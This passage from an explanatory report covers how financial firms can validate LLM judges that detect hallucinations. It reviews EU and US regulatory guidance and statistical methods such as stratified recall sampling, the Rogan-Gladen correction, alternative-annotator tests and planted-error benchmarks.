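The argument draws on experience validating systems for financial institutions, but it includes no experiment showing that banks that follow the advice have fewer failures. The list of checks is long, with little guidance on which to do first. The cost rule can help set priorities because it directs effort to the claims whose errors would be most expensive. Despite these limits, the central point holds for FinGround, where a perfect score on calculated claims did not prevent misses in use.

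### The EU AI Act

Guo and colleagues designed FinGround with the EU's AI Act in mind, and expected its rules for high-risk financial systems to apply from August 2026. They cite Article 14, which requires human oversight by people who are able to stay aware of automation bias. They also cite Article 15, which requires "an appropriate level of accuracy" and obliges the provider to declare the system's accuracy and the metrics used. They describe Article 15 as requiring "accuracy guarantees", which is too strong. Neither article sets a minimum kappa, recall or precision.

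The August 2026 date was correct when they wrote, but the EU has since postponed it. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act and entered into force on 27 July 2026. The Council of the EU's *Timeline* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those embedded in products. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the delay covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, which include Articles 14 and 15.

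The late arrival of technical standards for complying with the high-risk rules was one reason for the delay. Those standards could eventually specify how to measure accuracy. Until they exist, a provider has to decide what level of accuracy is appropriate and be able to defend the choice.

A system that answers questions about company filings is probably not high-risk in any case. The stand-alone category covers the uses listed in Annex III of the Act. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement as examples. The credit entry concerns individuals' creditworthiness, so it doesn't cover an analyst's question about Harrow's margins. The same software could become high-risk if a bank used it to help decide whether a person gets a loan. *Benchmarks Are Not Validation* also notes that systems built on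 one model can have different obligations depending on their purpose.

Providers and companies that use AI must take measures to support their staff's understanding of it, whatever the risk category. The amendment softened an earlier obligation to ensure that understanding. For a compliance team, these measures could reasonably include teaching analysts that "supported" means consistent with the retrieved passages, not necessarily true.

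### US banks and brokers

The main US guidance on testing banks' models now leaves out generative AI. The Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation issued *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) on 17 April to replace guidance from 2011. A footnote excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving" and leaves each bank to choose appropriate controls through its own risk management. The guidance does cover other AI models, so it might apply to a trained classifier that scores claims without writing text, but it would not apply to an LLM that does the same job.

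The guidance sets no performance threshold, even for the models it covers, and refers instead to thresholds that a bank has set for itself. A bank that departs from the guidance will not face supervisory criticism for that alone, but supervisors can still act if poor management of a model leads to a violation of law or to unsafe practices. The OCC announced in its bulletin on the guidance, *Model Risk Management* (2026), that the agencies would ask for information about banks' use of AI, including generative AI.

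When a model relies heavily on expert judgment, the agencies suggest in their guidance comparing its outputs with real outcomes to evaluate the quality of that judgment. The guidance does not formally apply to LLM judges, but this suggestion would be useful for them. For a hallucination judge, it would mean testing the experts' labels, for example against later corrections, as well as the judge's agreement with those labels.

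On 4 November 2026 the OCC issued *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its own examiners that does address generative AI. "Super intelligence" is the federal government's current term for AI in general. The OCC suggests that a bank could apply stronger controls where failure would have worse consequences, however simple the technology. For example, a simple rules-based agent allowed to initiate payments could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps with internal drafts. The reasoning behind the cost rule is similar.

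According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), this extends to monitoring, where banks may adjust their metrics and thresholds to the consequences of each use and may track rare events that could cause material harm as well as average performance. For example, a bank could track a judge's miss rate on revenue figures in published documents. But the framework creates no enforceable standards, so it can't impose a minimum level of agreement with experts. Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) also reports that the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against the framework.

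Pape (2026) reports in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* that state agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, and that in September their umbrella group published questions, document requests and risk tiers for examiners.

Brokers have different rules. FINRA, the industry body that regulates US brokers, reminded them in Regulatory Notice 24-09 (June 2024) that its existing rules apply to generative AI as they do to other technology. A broker that uses generative AI to supervise its staff should have policies covering the model's reliability and accuracy, but the notice sets no numerical standard for either.

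## Tests that ask for more than agreement

A firm that wants to know how many hallucinations its judge misses can measure recall directly instead of inferring it from kappa. This is expensive because hallucinations are rare, so experts must be paid to review many outputs to find enough of them.

### Recall with a margin of error

If a judge's true recall is p, this many hallucinated items are needed to measure it with a given 95% margin of error:

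> n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / margin²

Measuring a recall of 90% to within 5 percentage points takes about 138 hallucinated claims (3.84 × 0.09 / 0.0025). If 5% of claims are hallucinated, an expert would have to label about 2,800 random claims to find that many, which is 47 hours of work at a minute per claim. The same sample would contain about 2,660 supported claims, enough to measure a specificity of 94% to within one percentage point.

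FinGround's 200 examples give a much rougher figure. GPT-4o's recall of 92% in the reconstructed table has a confidence interval of 83% to 96%.

*Stratified sampling* can reduce the labelling work. The tester draws separately from groups such as flagged and passed claims, then gives each labelled claim a weight, as in the earlier example, equal to the size of its group divided by the number of claims labelled in that group.

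The choice of groups matters a lot. Suppose a firm's judge, with 90% recall and 94% specificity, checks 10,000 claims, 500 of which are hallucinated. It flags 1,020 claims, of which 450 are hallucinated, and passes 8,980, of which 50 are hallucinated. The firm can afford 500 labels.

| How the firm spends 500 labels | Approximate margin on recall |
|---|---|
| Random sample of all claims | ±12 points |
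| 250 flagged and 250 passed claims | ±15 points |
| 100 flagged, 250 passed but suspicious, 150 other passed claims | ±7 points |

Splitting the sample evenly between flagged and passed claims improves the estimate of precision but worsens the estimate of recall. Each of the 250 passed claims represents 36 others, and the sample will typically contain one or two misses. One miss would give an estimated recall of about 93%, and three would give 81%.

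The last row assumes that a second, stricter check flags 1,000 of the passed claims, including 45 of the 50 misses. This check could be another judge or a rule that flags every claim with a hedge or a calculated figure. The firm still has to label some of the remaining claims, because otherwise it would be assuming that they contain no misses. A single miss among the 150 it labels would represent 53 claims and lower the estimate to about 82%.

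### Correcting a hallucination rate

Firms also use judges to estimate how often a system hallucinates, and the share of claims that a judge flags is usually a biased estimate. It includes false alarms and leaves out misses:

> flagged rate = true rate × recall + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives a correction that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published for medical screening tests in 1978:

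> true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (recall + specificity − 1)

If a judge with 90% recall and 94% specificity flags 14% of claims, the true hallucination rate is (0.14 + 0.94 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.94 − 1), or 9.5%. The raw figure is almost 50% higher than the true rate because 5.4 of every 14 flags are false alarms. This judge's raw figure is too high when the true rate is below 37.5% and too low when it is above that.

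*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends this correction for LLM judges and adds a confidence interval that accounts for uncertainty in recall and specificity. In the paper's simulations, intervals around the raw rate almost never contained the true value, while the corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time.

The interval can be wide. If the 14% comes from 10,000 claims, and the firm estimated recall and specificity from 100 hallucinated and 100 supported claims, the corrected rate is 9.5% give or take about 5 points. Nearly all of that uncertainty comes from specificity, since most claims are supported. Lee and colleagues therefore suggest a small pilot, followed by an uneven split of the labels:

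> supported / hallucinated ≈ (1 / flagged rate − 1) × √[(1 − specificity) / (1 − recall)]

Here the formula gives about 165 supported and 35 hallucinated claims, which narrows the margin to about 4 points. But having experts label 200 random claims, without using the judge, would also give a margin of about 4 points. Lee and colleagues found a similar result when they tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two models' answers. None of the judges was accurate enough for the correction to beat an estimate made directly from the same labels.

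The correction is more useful when a firm can reuse the labels. If the judge's recall and specificity stay the same, the firm can correct June's rate with the labels it used for January's, even if hallucinations have become more or less common.

### When the correction fails

The denominator, recall + specificity − 1, is called *Youden's J*. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose flags are unrelated to the truth. Any error in the numerator is divided by J, so it grows by about 19% when J is 0.84 and tenfold when J is 0.1.

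Even a good judge can produce a misleading estimate if its error rates on the labelled sample differ from those on the claims being counted. If specificity were 92% in the example above, the true rate would be 7.3% instead of 9.5%. At the original specificity, a flagged rate below 6% would give a negative estimate. This could happen by chance or because the judge raises fewer false alarms on the new claims than it did on the sample.

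Comparing two models is riskier still, because the judge may be less accurate on one model's answers. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared Google's Gemma 3 12B with Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions with known answers. Gemma was more accurate by 4.8 points. The judge, Mistral Large, had a J of 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's, and its raw verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates widened that false gap to 33 points, with a confidence interval of 19 to 49.

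On mathematics questions, the two values of J were 0.40 and 0.52, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The models were almost tied, but the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero. A shared correction can therefore be wrong even when the values of J are similar.

Fiedler had better results with PPI++, a method that needs separate labels for each model:

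> corrected rate = rate in the labelled sample + λ × (flagged rate overall − flagged rate in the labelled sample)

The weight λ shrinks towards zero as the judge gets worse, so the estimate relies more on the human labels and avoids magnifying the judge's errors. On biology, the estimate put Gemma ahead by 14.9 points, about three times the true gap. Fiedler advises researchers to report recall, specificity and J with confidence intervals, and to make weaker claims when J is low or differs between models.

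Such differences are plausible in finance, where FinGround's small judge did worse on answers from other companies' models. A bank that used one set of error rates to compare two suppliers could rank them wrongly.

### Could the judge replace one of the experts?

The *alternative annotator test*, or alt-test, compares an LLM judge's performance with that of another expert, which neither recall nor a corrected rate does. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, designed it for at least three people who label the same items.

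Suppose experts A, B and C have labelled 100 claims. The test leaves out A and compares A with the judge on each claim. Whichever of them agrees with more of the other two experts scores a point, and both score if they tie. The test then checks whether the judge's share of points is significantly higher than A's share minus an allowance, ε. It repeats this for B and C, with a correction for running several tests, and the judge passes if it succeeds against at least half of the experts.

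The allowance reflects the money and time a judge saves. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for trained workers and 0.1 for crowd workers. They recommend at least 30 items and find that 50 to 100 are usually enough, although an allowance of 0.1 typically requires 100 to 150. On nine of their ten datasets, at least one of six LLMs passed with some prompting method.

An allowance of 0.2 is generous for compliance work. If the three experts agreed on all 100 claims and the judge contradicted them on 13, the judge would still pass with 87 points to each expert's 100. If only 10 of the 100 claims were hallucinated, even a judge that flagged nothing would pass. Calderon and colleagues offer a modification for datasets in which one label dominates, and they accept that the allowance should also depend on the cost of mistakes. But a much smaller allowance is hard to meet. With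 an allowance below 0.05, the four LLMs they examined failed on every dataset except one.

Their successor test, *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026), handles both problems better. It also lets different people label different items, as long as each item has at least three human labels. The test repeatedly draws a random sample of items with three human labels each, replaces one label per item with the judge's, and recalculates Krippendorff's alpha. The judge passes if alpha falls by no more than a margin, by default 10% of the experts' own disagreement. For experts with an alpha of 0.83, the margin would be only 0.017. In the example of 10 hallucinated claims and a judge that flags nothing, alpha would drop from 1 to about 0.47, and the judge would fail.

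Omar and colleagues tested 18 LLMs on 20 datasets, none of them financial. The LLMs passed the test in 35% of the pairings of LLM and dataset with a standard prompt, and in 47% with each model's best prompt. About 100 items were often enough to run the test, though yes/no labels need more. One image dataset had known correct answers, so the researchers could check the test itself. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as people passed, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did.

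Guo and colleagues could run either test on their existing labels for the 200 examples. Like kappa, both tests would miss a mistake that the experts and the judge share.

### Letting experts accept both labels

All of these methods assume that each claim has one correct label. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) drop that assumption in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*. They ask raters for every label they consider reasonable (a *response set*) instead of a single forced choice.

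Suppose five experts assess "Harrow faces steel shortages". Two accept only "hallucinated", one accepts only "supported", and two accept both. If those two had to choose and split evenly, the results would look like this:

| | Hallucinated | Supported |
|---|---|---|
| Experts who choose the label when forced | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Experts who consider the label reasonable | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

The claim is hallucinated by majority vote, so a judge that answers "supported" is wrong. Both answers are right if a label counts as acceptable when at least half of the experts consider it reasonable. A judge can also give a response set, which contains every label it accepts. The tester then uses mean squared error to compare the set with the share of experts who consider each label reasonable. For this claim, a judge that accepts both labels has an error of 0.10, and one that accepts only "hallucinated"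 has an error of 0.20.

Forced choices can make experts and judges appear to disagree about a claim they interpret the same way. When a hedge has two reasonable readings, experts may usually choose "supported" and a judge may usually choose "hallucinated", even if both would accept either label. This could partly explain GPT-4o's "conservatism" on ambiguous wording, and response sets from the experts and GPT-4o would show whether it does.

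Guerdan and colleagues found in simulations that ordinary agreement measures were unreliable for choosing a judge under these conditions. The published version of the study, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, covers 11 real rating tasks and nine commercial LLMs. The judge chosen by forced-choice agreement performed up to 31% worse than the one chosen with response sets. The tasks in the earlier version concerned qualities such as toxicity. Response sets would probably help less with financial claims, because most of those have one right label.

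Another option, which requires fewer ratings, is to add a third label, "both are reasonable", and tell experts to use it whenever it applies. In the simulations, one rating per item with this label was as useful for choosing a judge as three ratings without it.

### Errors planted on purpose

Testers can avoid much of the search for rare hallucinations by creating them. If a tester changes "$840 million" to "$850 million" in a supported claim, the tester already knows the correct label. Measuring a judge's recall on one kind of error to within 5 points then takes about 138 edits instead of thousands of expert labels.

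Ji and colleagues built *PHANTOM* to test judges on financial documents of different lengths. They took passages of about 500 tokens (word fragments) from four types of SEC filing: annual reports, reports of major events, fund summaries and the proxy statements that companies send before shareholder votes. Llama-3.3-70B wrote faithful and hallucinated answers to questions about the passages, and human annotators checked answers. The researchers then surrounded each passage with more text from real filings, up to 30,000 tokens, and placed the evidence at the beginning, middle or end. This let them reuse one set of checked answers at many document lengths. Judges did worse as the documents grew longer, and training a model with 7 billion parameters on similar examples substantially improved its performance.

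Judges can sometimes detect planted errors without checking the source. Chen and colleagues report that hallucinated answers in PHANTOM average 76.5 words and faithful ones 35.0. Judging by their figures, a rule that flags every answer longer than 55 words would catch about three-quarters of the hallucinated answers and pass about three-quarters of the faithful ones. Its kappa would be about 0.5, even though it uses no information from the filings. The mix of error types is also uneven, with 81.3% classed as misrepresentations of the source and 0.8% as contradictions.

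A model told to write an error sometimes writes a sound answer instead. Chen and colleagues asked a model for 454 hallucinated answers in each of nine categories, then separately checked whether each answer contained a hallucination. The check confirmed all 454 unsupported inferences, but only 78.8% of the errors about entities and 66.3% of the errors written in PHANTOM's general style. Without it, 153 sound answers in that last group would have counted as hallucinations, and a perfect judge would have appeared to miss a third of the group's hallucinations.

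The judge in that study missed 19% to 24% of the planted errors whether the documents were short or long, which conflicts with PHANTOM's results. The effect of length may depend on the judge or on how the errors were made. The miss rate varied more by question than by document length. For 80 of the 454 questions the judge caught every planted error, and for four it caught none. Testers should therefore spread planted errors over many questions instead of planting several in a few answers.

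Natural hallucinations are usually harder to label than planted ones and may be harder to catch. A model that misreads a table may repeat the wrong figure consistently and build a plausible explanation on it, while an edited figure often clashes with the rest of the answer. Checks on planted errors also tend to remove doubtful cases, such as a slightly strengthened hedge. Gun's two judges of economic shocks, for example, disagreed only on records without planted defects.

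Recall on planted errors is best used as a screening test. A judge that misses swapped years is unfit for use on filings, but one that catches them all may still miss errors that models make on their own. Planted errors also don't show how often hallucinations occur or how often the judge flags correct claims.

### Several judges, with experts for the splits

Another way to save expert time is to run several judges and send people only the items on which the judges disagree. Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *FAITH* while building a financial benchmark that hides a number in the text of an annual report and has a model recover it from the report's tables. This task is fair only if the tables and surrounding text contain enough information, so the researchers needed to label each number as answerable or unanswerable.

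At least two financial experts labelled each of 1,124 numbers from nine companies' 10-K filings, and a senior reviewer settled disagreements. Fleiss' kappa among the experts was 0.905. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro then labelled the same numbers.

| Models' verdicts | Numbers | Majority verdict matches the experts |
|---|---|---|
| All three "unanswerable" | 627 | 626 (99.8%) |
| All three "answerable" | 287 | 276 (96.2%) |
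| Two "unanswerable", one "answerable" | 175 | 164 (93.7%) |
| Two "answerable", one "unanswerable" | 35 | 12 (34.3%) |

The unanimous verdicts cover 81% of the numbers and contain 12 errors. On the other 210 numbers, the majority verdict was right 84% of the time. That is worse than calling all 210 unanswerable, which would have been right 89% of the time because the experts found only 23 of them answerable.

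Expert review would help most on the 35 numbers in the last row. Accepting every majority verdict would leave 46 errors. Having experts check only those 35 numbers would halve that to 23, and having them check all 210 splits would leave the 12 unanimous errors.

Unanimous errors are the weak point of this approach, because nobody reviews them. The three models wrongly agreed that 11 unanswerable numbers were answerable. Given how often each model erred, independent mistakes would have produced fewer than one such case on average. Using models from three companies evidently did not prevent shared mistakes. A firm should have experts label a random sample of the unanimous verdicts as well, particularly the favourable ones.

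Zhang and colleagues tested whether a number can be recovered, which is a narrower question than whether a filing supports a claim. Their test involves little hedged wording, so three judges assessing risk disclosures would probably disagree more often and might agree on more mistakes.

### When to test again

A judge's test results apply only to the model, prompt and kind of input tested. If any of these changes, the judge must be tested again, either on the existing expert labels or, for some changes, on new ones.

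| What changed | Can the firm reuse its old labels? | What it should do |
|---|---|---|
| The judge's model, version or prompt | Yes | Rerun the judge on the labelled claims and compare its old and new verdicts |
| The type of document, such as fund summaries instead of annual reports | No | Have experts label a new sample |
| The model that writes the answers | No | Have experts label some of the new model's answers |
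| The search step | Only if the experts used the whole filing | Rerun the search and the judge on the labelled claims |
| Only the share of claims that are hallucinated | Yes | Keep recall and specificity, and recalculate precision and kappa |

*AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas* (Diep, 2025) is an example of the first case. The study used an LLM judge to decide whether chatbots given a human profession admitted to being AI. Diep labelled 200 responses without seeing the judge's verdicts, then found and corrected wording errors in the judge's prompt. The corrected judge gave the same verdicts as before on the 177 responses that were unchanged in the final dataset, with a kappa of 0.895 against Diep's labels. Diep also recalculated the study's main results under many plausible pairs of judge error rates. Each pair applied equally to all groups of responses, so this could not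 show whether the judge erred more on some groups than on others.

If developers keep adjusting the prompt until the judge scores well on the same 200 labelled claims, the score will stop predicting how well the judge performs on new ones. They can prevent this by setting aside some of the claims for the final test only.

For a judge that works on several types of document, Calderon and colleagues recommend running the alt-test separately in each domain, correcting for the total number of comparisons, and reporting how many domains the judge passes in.

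A firm should also investigate if the flagged rate changes when the firm has changed nothing. Suppose the rate for the judge with 90% recall and 94% specificity rises from 14% to 20%. The true hallucination rate may have risen from 9.5% to 16.7%, or specificity may have fallen from 94% to about 87%. Rerunning the judge on the old labelled claims will show whether the supplier has altered the model. If the verdicts are the same, the answers or the documents have probably changed, and experts will have to label a new sample to find out how.
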